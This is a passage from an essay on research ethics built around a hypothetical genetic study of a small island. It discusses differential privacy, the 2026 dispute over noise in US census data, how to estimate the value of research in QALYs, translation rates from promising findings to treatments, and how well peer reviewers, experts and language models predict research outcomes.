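The answers can still reveal information about individuals. Das and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation*, explain that staff at a data center should consider everything the agency has already released, but that this is infeasible with traditional methods. The staff instead use simple rules, such as requiring a minimum number of records behind each result.

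Withholding small counts has the same weakness. If a table gives a total of 90 cases and the visible cells add up to 87, anyone can work out that the hidden cell contains three. To prevent this, the agency has to hide more cells, and a variant carried by six islanders may disappear from the tables.

Large counts aren't safe either. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a census block, the smallest area for which the US census publishes figures. If the Census Bureau publishes the exact proportion of Hispanic residents, someone who knows the ethnicity of everyone but one person can work out the last person's. This is true whether the block has ten people or a thousand, although few attackers would know so much about a thousand. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved more generally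 that publishing too many statistics too accurately lets outsiders reconstruct the underlying records almost exactly.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A publishing method M satisfies the definition if, for every set B of possible results,

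Pr[M(D) in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in B]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. An exact count can't meet this condition, because changing one record can make a previously impossible count certain.

The usual solution is to add random noise. One person can change a count by at most one, so noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough. That is about 14 when epsilon is 0.1. The noise is the same size whether the count is 6 or 900,000, so its relative effect depends on how many people there are to count:

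| Count | True number | Noise at epsilon 0.1 | Noise at epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islanders who carry a rare variant | 6 | 236% | 24% |
| Islanders with the disease | 90 | 16% | 1.6% |
| Cases in a large country | 900,000 | 0.0016% | 0.00016% |

A large country can therefore protect its patients and lose almost no information, while the island loses much of what made it worth studying. At epsilon 0.1, the island's published carrier count would have a 27% chance of being zero or negative.

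Raising epsilon from 0.1 to 1 makes the figures more useful but weakens the protection. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has the disease. If people's records are independent of one another, the published figures could raise that estimate to at most 52% when epsilon is 0.1 and at most 73% when it is 1.

Epsilon adds up across publications, so twenty overlapping counts at 0.1 each could add up to a total of 2. To keep the total at 0.1, the researchers would have to give each count an epsilon of 0.005, which would add noise with a standard deviation of 283 on an island of 300 people. They would do better to apply the necessity test again and publish only the few figures they need.

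Some estimates already contain enough randomness to protect privacy. Agencies often estimate a small area's rate with a model that blends the area's own survey result with an average from other areas. Das and Drechsler showed that publishing a random draw from the model's range of plausible values, instead of its best estimate, satisfies a somewhat weaker form of differential privacy without added noise. They tested this on estimates of poverty in 2,462 U.S. areas and smoking in 52 areas of Washington state.

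The protection depended less on sample size than on how unevenly the survey weighted its respondents. Surveys count some people more heavily so that the sample resembles the population, and those people have more influence on the result. Other things being equal, doubling the largest weight relative to the average quadruples the privacy loss on the paper's measure. The median epsilon was 1.8 for poverty and 3.1 for smoking, but epsilon reached 46 in one area with 42 respondents, which guarantees practically no privacy. These figures also leave out some leakage, because the calculation treats as known certain quantities that agencies estimate from the same confidential data.

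Blending also works poorly for the island. In the typical Washington area, more than half of the smoking estimate came from the shared average. The same method would pull the island's 30% towards the worldwide rate of under 4%, shrinking the difference that brought the researchers there.

### Why noise does not protect the group

At epsilon 0.1, the published number of sick islanders would have a 94% chance of falling between 62 and 118, or 21% to 39% of the population. Even 21% is more than five times the worldwide rate. An employer who wants to avoid hiring sick people would draw much the same conclusion from any figure in that range.

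Differential privacy is designed to hide one person's contribution while still letting others learn about the population. Most of the expected harm to the island comes from those facts about the population. If the researchers could reduce the chance of personal exposure to zero, the expected loss would fall only from 7.5 to 6 QALYs.

During the Second World War, the Census Bureau supplied the US Army with figures on small areas to help it intern Japanese Americans. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hardly have concealed a neighbourhood where several hundred of them lived.

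Noise also does little for the 60 refusers, because the file reveals information about them through their relatives. Abowd and Schmutte point out that the limit on what an attacker can learn about a person, such as the 52% above, assumes that people's records are independent. The genomes of parents, children and cousins are not independent, so only a weaker guarantee holds: an attacker learns about as much about someone whether or not that person's own record is included. An attacker could still learn a lot about a refuser who has many relatives in the study.

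### Choosing how much protection to buy

The mathematics of differential privacy doesn't determine how large epsilon should be. Abowd and Schmutte treat the choice as an economic problem in which, beyond a certain point, a statistical agency can publish more accurate figures only by giving the people in its data less privacy. They treat both accuracy and privacy as public goods, because everyone receives the same guarantee of protection and one person's use of the figures doesn't leave less for others.

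In their model, each person loses some welfare for every unit of epsilon and gains some for every unit of accuracy, measured by how small the expected squared error is. A utilitarian planner adds up these gains and losses across the population. The best epsilon is the one at which a slight increase would reduce total welfare through lost privacy by as much as it would raise it through greater accuracy.

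Abowd and Schmutte illustrate the model with a federal programme that funds schools according to how many disadvantaged children live in each district. Noise in the counts would send some districts too much money and others too little. The calculation covers about 13,000 districts and 46 million children. They set the harm from each unit of epsilon at $1,400 per child, roughly what identity theft costs a victim who loses money. With equal weight on privacy and accuracy, the best epsilon is 2.52, and the typical error is $2,509 per district, or about 70 cents per pupil. At an epsilon of 0.1, the error rises to $63,000 per district, or $18 per pupil, enough for seven days of school lunches.

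The best epsilon is not very sensitive to the choice of $1,400, because it varies with the cube root of that number. If the harm were ten times as large, the best epsilon would fall only to about 1.2. For 0.1 to be the best choice, the harm would have to be about $22 million per child for each unit of epsilon. People who recommend values that low must therefore either value privacy extremely highly or reject the model. Rejecting it can be reasonable because, for example, identity theft is a poor stand-in for shame or discrimination, and harm may not rise in proportion to epsilon.

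Abowd and Schmutte admit that the values their model needs have barely been measured. Researchers have surveyed people about privacy, but it's unclear how well the answers predict what people do when the risk changes. Abowd and Schmutte found "virtually no evidence" on the social value of public statistics, or on the value of making them more accurate.

A market wouldn't solve the problem. In Abowd and colleagues' model, a company pays people for the use of their records and sells the resulting statistic. It provides only as much accuracy as the customer who values it most will pay for, since everyone else can use the published statistic for free. This leads to less accuracy and more privacy than would be best for society. A company that studied the island might face similar incentives if it couldn't charge most of the people who benefited from its findings.

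The island also differs from the census in who benefits. The people whose privacy is at stake in a census are roughly the same people who benefit from the data, whereas here 300 people would lose privacy and most of the possible beneficiaries have never heard of them. We can still use the model to add up the gains and losses, but doing so assumes that society may give up the islanders' privacy for other people's benefit.

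### The dispute over noise in the US census

The Census Bureau has used some form of noise for decades, and it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census while Abowd was its chief scientist. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, gives the history. Officials argued that faster computers and commercial databases had made people easier to re-identify. The Bureau kept state totals exact because they determine seats in Congress, but it added noise to detailed local figures. Many users feared those figures would be useless for drawing voting districts, and Alabama sued to block the change. The case was dropped, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy data.

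On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the practice. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) directs the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to rely on coarsening, which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

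The department argues that noise damaged public confidence in its statistics. The concern is reasonable, because residents of a tiny town may notice when an official figure is wrong. But a spokesperson who complained of "indiscriminate" noise gave NPR no examples when asked. An agency that uses differential privacy can also publish how much noise it added, so users can account for it.

Critics mainly argue that removing noise won't produce exact local figures, because the law still requires confidentiality. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) points out that the Bureau developed noise to publish more data on small places and populations. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR that the Bureau might no longer be able to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. Abowd said that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically".

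Abowd helped design the system that the order bans, so he is not a neutral judge. But the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), which supports the order, also acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and groups.

For a county the size of the island, adding noise might change a reported count of 90 cases to 76 or 104. Coarsening might replace the count with "50 to 100", or combine the county with its neighbours. Combining areas could be particularly damaging for a small tribal reservation, because the resulting figure would no longer describe the tribe. Noise could also badly distort a small tribe's numbers, so neither method gives the tribe figures that are both detailed and reliable.

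The order's practical effects are still uncertain. Census officials said in August 2026 that they were not discontinuing any data products, according to the Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26*. The same month, the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* reported an indefinite delay to data from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey. Both can be true, since a product can continue but arrive late or with less detail. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing its methods for the annual survey by 2029. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

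The order doesn't cover reports by outside researchers working in the federal research data centers, so those reports may still use noise. Some of the most detailed figures on very small places may therefore come from individual studies instead of official tables.

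## Estimating the value of knowledge before it exists

Once the researchers have reduced the intrusion as far as they reasonably can, reviewers have to estimate the study's expected value. Nobody knows yet what it will find, so they weight each possible benefit by its probability, as they did with the harms. Earl, Dawson and Rid (2024), in *The Social Value Misconception in Clinical Research*, separate how much a study's data could improve health from how likely the data are to do so. Several things can go wrong with each, and an estimate that lists them is easier for others to check.

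### The chain of factors

For a study like the island's, reviewers can multiply six numbers:

1. the chance that the study produces a valid finding
2. the chance that the finding changes medical practice
3. the number of people the change reaches
4. the health each of them gains per year
5. the number of years by which the change comes sooner
6. the share of the benefit that no other source would have supplied

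Rohrig, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models*, built a similar chain of estimates for trials that would deliberately infect volunteers to test tuberculosis vaccines. In their middle case, the trials have a 25% chance of bringing a better vaccine four years sooner, the vaccine cuts deaths by 30%, and 80% of people receive it. With 1.1 million deaths a year, that comes to 264,000 lives saved over ten years, with a low estimate of 26,400 and a high one of 1.1 million. Some of the team belonged to 1Day Sooner, a group that advocates such trials, but readers who distrust a number can replace it and redo the calculation. The team admits that combining all the pessimistic numbers in one case is arbitrary, since a trial with a poor chance of speeding up a vaccine could still lead to an effective one.

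The first factor covers both whether a study finishes and whether its result is true. Earl and colleagues describe how the philosopher Alan Wertheimer joined a leukaemia trial partly to help later patients, but the trial closed because too few people enrolled. If sick islanders refuse at the same rate as everyone else, about 72 of the 90 will take part, and each withdrawal makes a valid finding less likely.

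Reviewers can also use this factor to estimate how much a privacy protection would reduce a study's expected benefit. If removing the family tree cut the chance of a valid finding from 20% to 10%, it would halve the expected benefit. Estimating the contribution of each part of the study this way helps reviewers apply the necessity test. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* describes a method by Charles Weijer and Paul Miller in which reviewers also judge each procedure separately.

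The second factor is the hardest to estimate because finding a gene leads to a treatment only if someone works out what the gene does, a company develops a drug, and the drug passes its trials. Earl and colleagues cite research showing that 14% of drugs that enter the first phase of human testing eventually win approval. If that rate applied to the island's disease, a 2% chance of changing practice would mean a one-in-seven chance that the finding leads to a drug that reaches human testing, and a 0.02% chance would mean one in 700. Either could be a reasonable guess before anyone has found the gene.

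*The social value of clinical research* (Habets, van Delden and Bredenoord, 2014) reports that more than 75% of the 1,000 drugs that the US regulator approved from 1990 to 2002 were about as good as existing ones. An estimate of the health gain per person should therefore count only the improvement over the treatment patients would have received anyway.

### People with a problem and people a study helps

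A study could often help far fewer people than the millions or billions its supporters cite, because they usually count everyone who has the problem. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* examined whether supervising patients as they take their HIV drugs is worthwhile in sub-Saharan Africa, where about 24.4 million people had the virus. Only 37% of them were on treatment, and about 17% of those were at high risk of missing doses, so the decision could affect 1.6 million people, or one in 15 of those with the virus.

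Suppose that doctors have diagnosed half of the 300 million people with the island's disease, that the island's gene points to a cause shared by 40% of those diagnosed, and that half of the patients who share this cause can get the new treatment and keep taking it. The treatment then reaches 30 million people. Using the full 300 million in the calculation would overstate the benefit tenfold.

A large number of patients also doesn't show that a particular study is useful. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, argue that funders can use the burden of a disease to help spot neglected areas, but not to decide which research to do there. The 300 million patients are a reason to study the disease somehow, but they are equally a reason to study it on the mainland.

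### The estimate for the island

The two cases below differ only in the chance that a finding changes practice and in how much sooner the change comes. A gain of 0.05 QALY a year is about 18 extra days of full health each year.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a valid finding | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it changes practice | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| People reached | 30 million | 30 million |
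| Gain per person per year | 0.05 QALY | 0.05 QALY |
| Years sooner | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Expected benefit** | **30 QALYs** | **18,000 QALYs** |

The high figure is 600 times the low one. A factor of 100 comes from the chance of changing practice and a factor of six from the timing. The other inputs are guesses too, and including their uncertainty would widen the range further.

The study will probably benefit no patient, so neither total describes what is likely to happen. Even in the high case, where success would bring 4.5 million QALYs, the chance of success is one in 250, which leaves a 99.6% chance of no benefit. In the low case, success would bring 750,000 QALYs, and the chance is one in 25,000.

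Reviewers need to estimate how likely each case is, because they can't justify a figure just by picking one from the middle of the range. If they think the two cases are equally likely, the average is about 9,000 QALYs. If they give the high case only a 1% chance, the average falls to about 210, and most of that still comes from the high case. Two reviewers who disagree about the study's expected value are therefore mostly disagreeing about how likely the high case is.

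The islanders also need to know these odds. Earl and colleagues use the term "social value misconception" for participants' false beliefs about how much a study is likely to help others. They cite a survey in which 55% of people with HIV thought a cure was achievable within ten years, compared with 19% of specialist health workers. Nobody has measured how common the misconception is. But if the 240 islanders agreed because they heard that the study "could help 300 million people", some might have decided differently if they had known that the chance of helping anyone was one in 250 at best.

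### What the study adds

A study's counterfactual value is the benefit it adds beyond what people would have learned without it. Earl and colleagues give the example of ADVANTAGE, a trial with almost no counterfactual value. The drug company Merck ran it, supposedly to learn about a painkiller's side effects on the stomach, but Merck's marketing staff had designed it to get doctors to prescribe the drug. Merck's head of research called it "intellectually redundant" because the company started a better trial of the same question shortly afterwards. ADVANTAGE could therefore add little, however many people had stomach problems.

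Two factors in the island's chain account for knowledge that could come from elsewhere. The number of years by which the study speeds up the discovery reflects that someone else would probably find the gene eventually. The final factor covers knowledge that another source, such as an existing database, could supply at about the same time. Reviewers shouldn't reduce both factors for the same rival study, because that would count it twice.

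If another population could supply 90% of the value, only a tenth of the benefit would be due to the island, and the range would fall to between 3 and 1,800 QALYs. If reviewers don't know whether such a population exists, the range is 3 to 18,000, and the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest is ten times larger than it would be if they knew. This uncertainty is easier to reduce than most of the others, because the researchers can search existing databases without learning anything more about any islander.

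If the responsible variant is very rare elsewhere, no other population can replace the islanders in the study, but a test for the variant would help almost nobody off the island. The 30 million would then benefit only if the discovery led to a treatment for people who don't carry the variant.

### Value-of-information analysis

Decision theorists use a more formal method, valuing information by how much they expect it to improve decisions. If no possible result would change what anyone does, the information is worth nothing, however interesting it is.

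Let d be an option, θ (theta) the unknown facts, and B(d, θ) the benefit of choosing d when the facts are θ. E stands for the average over everything θ might be, and max picks the best option. Then:

Value of perfect information = E[max B(d, θ)] − max E[B(d, θ)]

The first term is the average benefit if the decision-maker learns the facts before choosing. The second is the benefit of choosing now and taking the option that looks best on average.

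Suppose a health service has to choose between an old drug that will give its patients 100 QALYs and a new one that will give them either 160 or 60, with equal probability. The new drug averages 110, so the service would choose it. If the service could first run a study to learn which result the new drug gives, it would get 160 half the time and keep the old drug for 100 the other half, for an average of 130. The information is worth the difference, 20 QALYs. If the new drug's worst result were 105 instead of 60, the service would choose it whatever the study found, and the information would be worth nothing.

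Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study of the original two drugs gave the right answer 80% of the time, it would be worth 10 QALYs instead of 20. If it were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the new drug would still average 100 QALYs even after a discouraging result, and the service would have no reason to switch. This supports London's point in *Social value, clinical equipoise, and research in a public health emergency* that the social value of information depends partly on whether it is good enough to support the decisions based on it.

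*Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (Woods, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a spreadsheet that health ministries can use. It measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In the paper's example, a programme should prevent 1,868 DALYs but uses money that would have prevented 1,500 elsewhere, a net gain of 368. More research would change the decision only if it showed that the programme's success rate was below about 7%. Given how unlikely that is, the research is worth at most 59 DALYs, even if it removes all the uncertainty.

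They also applied the method to HIV self-testing in Malawi. A one-year study of the programme's costs could prevent 67,000 DALYs by improving the decision. Research on its health outcomes could prevent 12,000, and only if the programme ran at the same time. Both studies concern the same disease in the same country, so an estimate based on the number of people with HIV would not have shown this difference.

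Value-of-information analysis works well for trials that compare known options, because analysts can list the choices and often have earlier evidence about each. They have much less to work with in exploratory research. *Decision-analytic modeling for early health technology assessment of medical devices* reviewed 19 studies of early-stage technologies and found that only two had used the method. One reason may be that early uncertainty is hard to express as probabilities. *How Useful Are Early Economic Models?* reports that one research team left the analysis out for this reason. The commentary criticises the omission and says the literature on early models uniformly recommends such methods.

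The island study's main benefit would come from a treatment that nobody has thought of yet, so analysts can't include it among the options. This is a more basic problem than a shortage of data. Analysts could add an imaginary treatment, but they would have to guess how likely it is and how well it would work. The chain of factors requires the same guesses, and a more sophisticated formula wouldn't make them any better.

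The analysis is still useful for narrower questions, such as whether doctors should screen every islander for the variant, which is a choice between known options. Reviewers can also apply its logic to their own decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes how to calculate the most that anyone could gain by learning more about a single input. Suppose reviewers would reject the island study if another population could supply the data, and approve it otherwise. They should find out whether another population could supply it before arguing about whether each patient would gain 0.05 or 0.06 QALY.

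### What counts as social value, and who can assess it

Ethicists disagree about what has social value. For Habets and colleagues, it is the treatment a trial tests, and its value is the improvement it should bring to patients or society. They judge separately whether the trial will help the treatment reach patients and whether the trial's design can answer its question. In one trial, researchers compared a new drug for infected foot ulcers with an antibiotic that nobody had shown to work on mild cases. The new drug was promising, partly because resistance to antibiotics was growing, and the trial met its goal. But the US regulator still required another trial, this time against a placebo, so the first did little to help the drug reach patients.

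This definition fits the island study poorly, because the study has no treatment to test. Habets and colleagues think that the pursuit of knowledge alone can't justify exposing people to harm, although a later use of that knowledge can have social value. The 2016 international guidelines fit the study better, because they also include information that contributes to further research. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* likewise includes a study's effects on other studies.

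The broader definition fits the way genetic discoveries help people, but it makes double counting easy. If a cure requires ten studies in a row and reviewers credit each with the whole cure, they use the same benefit to justify ten sets of harms.

In *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research*, Łuków (2022) accepts that people may value knowledge for its own sake, but holds that knowledge about only one person has no value to society. On this view, an experiment on the Hogan twins would need to teach researchers something about brains or consciousness in general, not only how these two girls experience the world.

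Van Delden and van der Graaf report a proposal by Nicola Barsdorf and Joseph Millum that social value should depend on both the size of the benefit and the priority that the beneficiaries deserve. The island's estimate would be 18,000 QALYs whether the 30 million patients were rich or poor, but Barsdorf and Millum's approach could give the study more value if the treatment reached people who were badly off.

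Scholars also disagree about whether research needs social value at all. In *The Social Value Requirement Reconsidered* (2014), Wertheimer challenged two standard arguments that it does. The first is that public money shouldn't pay for worthless research, but this has little bearing on studies that companies fund. The second is that worthless research exploits its subjects, which need not be true if they benefit from taking part. Van Delden and van der Graaf reply that private funding doesn't justify burdening people with research that has no social value. Wertheimer's argument gives the island study little support in any case, because the 60 refusers get no payment or care in return for what the study reveals about them. Earl and colleagues also note that even Wertheimer wanted a minimum of social value when participants volunteer to help others.

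The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's influential set of ethical principles for medical research. Kurihara, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research*, report that a draft revision described social value as the ultimate goal of research on people. The next draft left it out after people consulted on the text complained that the concept was vague.

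Van Delden and van der Graaf think ethics committees can assess social value if they proceed in steps. Researchers would set out how large an effect they expect, whether patients would notice it, and how it compares with the alternatives. The committee would then check their reasoning. Habets and colleagues would also have researchers discuss the likely benefits with patients before applying. Earl and colleagues are more doubtful. They point out that no validated measures of expected social value exist, and suggest that committees may lack the expertise to judge it except in egregious cases.

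Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, takes a position between these. Steel thinks a committee can reasonably judge whether a study's benefits exceed its risks, but admits that a full calculation would itself be a research project. Committees can't easily judge whether some other study would be better, because they see one proposal at a time and can't move the money elsewhere.

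A committee could probably catch a missing step in the island's chain, such as the use of 300 million patients instead of 30 million, and could ask what other databases contain. But its training wouldn't equip it to judge whether the chance of changing practice is 2% or 0.02%, and that uncertainty accounts for most of the range.

### Acting on a 600-fold range

Reviewers can decide without a precise estimate if a study is worth doing even at the low end of its range, or not worth doing even at the high end. Both ends of the range have to be plausible, though, and a case in which every factor is at its worst may be too pessimistic. On the island, a 2% chance of changing practice combined with a gain of half a year gives 3,000 QALYs, and a 0.02% chance combined with a gain of three years gives 180. If reviewers would make the same decision at 180 and at 3,000, they can worry less about the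 extremes.

Ranking possible studies avoids some of the guesswork. If researchers could study the same disease on the island or in a mainland database, the number of patients and the gain per patient would be the same for both, so reviewers would only have to compare the chances of a finding, the timing and the intrusion. Funders can do this more easily than ethics committees because they see many proposals and can pay for the best ones. But a ranking can't show whether the best option is good enough to go ahead.

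Another approach is to calculate the chance of success a study would need to break even, then ask whether the real chance is higher. Steel does this for a 2021 British trial that deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus. With 36 participants, each facing an estimated 0.0025% risk of death, the expected loss was 0.0009 lives. The pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, so preventing 2% of them would have saved 300,000 lives. Steel concludes that an early trial of this kind needed only a one-in-300-million chance of achieving that, roughly the odds of winning the US Powerball lottery.

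Critics of such trials had argued that they were unlikely to speed up vaccines, and Earl and colleagues report that several vaccines had already proved safe and effective by the time researchers had a working method. Steel replies that "unlikely" doesn't mean "less likely than winning the lottery". Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, sets a stricter standard, under which social value requires some expectation that the benefit will occur. Łuków goes further and argues that hoped-for knowledge can't by itself justify exposing people to risk, because nobody yet knows whether the study can provide it.

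Łuków's argument would apply equally to harm, since nobody knows whether the harm will occur either, yet reviewers still have to take it seriously. Evans's worry is harder to dismiss. Steel argues for calculating because intuition can't distinguish a chance of one in ten thousand from one in ten trillion. But the calculation still needs a probability, and for a one-off event there may be no evidence that distinguishes the two. Break-even figures are most useful when they are high enough for people to have relevant experience.

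The island's figure is less extreme than the coronavirus trial's. With a gain of half a year, the study's expected benefit would equal its expected harm of 7.5 QALYs if a valid finding had a one-in-20,000 chance of changing practice, or a one-in-2,000 chance if another population could supply 90% of the value. Reviewers could then ask geneticists whether more than one in 2,000 such discoveries leads to a new treatment, which is an easier question than what the exact chance is.

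Finally, reviewers can approve a study in stages and decide after each one whether to continue. Hall, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *The use of early decision modelling and value of information analysis*, tested whether a value-of-information analysis using a trial's preliminary data could help decide whether to continue the trial. Ganguli‐Mitra, Dove and colleagues (2017), in *Reconfiguring Social Value in Health Research Through the Lens of Liminality*, argue more broadly that a study's social value changes as it proceeds, so a single assessment at the start is not enough. For example, a collection of brain scans could become more valuable once researchers link it to medical records. The link would also make the intrusion worse, so reviewers would have to estimate both the value and the harm again.

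In the island case, the researchers could first search existing databases for another suitable population. A search with a 40% chance of finding one would have the same chance of sparing the islanders the whole intrusion. If the search found none, the researchers could study a few volunteer families, and sequence the remaining volunteers only if a promising region of the genome turned up. Working in stages helps less once data have left the researchers' control, because stopping a study doesn't retrieve the copies.

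The search also takes time. If it took six months and the island study then went ahead, the delay would remove a sixth of the benefit in the high case. In the low case, it would remove all of the benefit, which is getting the treatment six months sooner.

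## How well the value of research has been predicted

The island estimate runs from 30 to 18,000 QALYs, mostly because nobody knows whether a valid finding has a 2% or a 0.02% chance of changing medical practice. To estimate that chance before a study is done, reviewers can look at what became of earlier discoveries and how well experts predicted which ones would be useful.

### From promising findings to treatments

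*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) identified 101 papers, published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the promised technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a positive result. Five had a licence, and doctors used only one of those widely. The researchers selected papers for their promises rather than their outcomes, so the count includes forgotten failures.

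The papers in this record described technologies that someone could develop, whereas a gene is only a clue to what a treatment might do. If the island's finding were of the same kind as theirs, the record would favour the high case, because one success in 101 is about 13 times as likely if the true rate is 2% as if it is 0.02%. Given the difference, a reviewer might reasonably cut the observed 1% by a factor of ten, to 0.1%. The island study would then be worth 150 QALYs if it brought a treatment forward by six months, or 900 if it did so by three years. The factor of ten is a guess, and one success is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%.

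Research that starts from animal experiments has a similar record. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) used 122 reviews to examine 281 therapies at least ten years after the first animal test. Half had reached a study in people, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval. The approval rate was 20% for 15 cancer therapies, 1% for 166 circulatory disease therapies and zero for 16 mental health therapies, so the average for all of medicine could be badly wrong for a particular disease. The paper also reports 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, and concludes that translation may work better than critics think. But that comparison includes pilot studies and case series, and a therapy can do well in those and still fail later.

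*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries and found that 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with a known outcome, regulators had approved three as new drugs for the injury studied.

Some of these failures may reflect poor choices about what to test. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a review of 1,026 stroke drugs tested in animals. The drugs that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the drugs that didn't, so the selection did not favor drugs with better animal results. Commercial interest seems to matter more. In the study of 101 papers, technologies whose papers had an author from industry reached human testing about eight times as fast, although companies may have joined the most promising projects.

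### Average returns and single studies

Supporters of medical research often point to its average return. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* cites estimates that every dollar from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produces at least $2.20 to $2.60 in economic activity. That figure includes researchers' wages, which the NIH pays whether or not they discover anything, so it is a poor measure of health gains. A 2008 British report, *Medical Research: What's it worth?*, tried to value those gains. It put the return on public and charitable spending on cardiovascular research at about 9% a year, but the estimate depended heavily on how much of the improvement in patients' health the analysts credited to British research.

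Even a perfect estimate of the average value of studies would be little help in predicting the value of any one of them. Suppose a funder pays for 1,000 independent studies, each with a 1% chance of leading to a treatment. It can expect about ten successes, with a 96% chance of between four and 16. The funder can therefore predict its overall results fairly well, even though any given study will probably fail. The islanders cannot rely on this averaging because they take part in only one study.

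The average also covers every kind of research, including large studies that expose nobody in particular. If the island study didn't go ahead, the money could pay for one of those. Reviewers therefore need to know whether the island study is better than the alternatives, and they can't learn that from a high average return for medical research.

### How well reviewers pick the better studies

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 NIH grants with what the grants produced. Among applicants who looked similar on paper, a score one standard deviation better predicted 16% more citations and 8% more publications, according to slides from COSSA (2015), an association that represents US social scientists.

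Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1% of the differences in productivity. If the NIH funded half of these grants and chose them by score, a grant from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

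These results are compatible because reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones but add little when choosing among the strong ones. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest drawing lots within the top fifth. Neither analysis covers rejected applications, so both may underestimate how much reviewers help by keeping out the worst.

Both analyses also measure success by papers, citations or patents. The COSSA slides mention that the "best" project could instead mean the one whose treatments save the most QALYs, but neither analysis tested scores against that measure. Reviewers who can predict which work other scientists will cite may not be able to predict which work will help patients.

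Reviewers also often disagree with each other. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications under NIH procedures and found no agreement about their quality. An application's rating seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat better agreement in a much larger sample of 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. It estimated reliability at 0.50 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that scores differ only because the applications do. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for just 3% of the disagreement, so replacing them would hardly reduce it. Earlier studies estimated a single reviewer's reliability at 0.17 to 0.37. At those levels, a funder would need six to 15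 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability.

A committee judging the island study could therefore ask several geneticists for separate estimates and average them. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it won't help if all the geneticists overrate genetics.

### Forecasts by experts and language models

Forecasts of what an experiment will find are easier to test than forecasts of how much good it will do, because the answer comes sooner. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts and language models to predict 405 results in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20% of the time and the models 14% to 26% of the time. But the experts were good at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on results they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment,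 and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time no matter how predictable they rated the result.

Developers have since replaced the models in that test, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the finding about human experts is more useful for the island. Reviewers should ask geneticists both what result they expect from the study and how predictable that result is. If the geneticists say it can't be predicted, reviewers should give their forecasts little weight.

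Newer models do fairly well at forecasting experiments in machine learning. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing a program and asked five models how much each would change the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large changes. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, similarly found that simulations of people taking part in foreign-policy experiments reproduced the direction of the effects but could get their size wrong. For the island, reviewers need to know the size of the benefit, since nobody doubts that a cure would be good.

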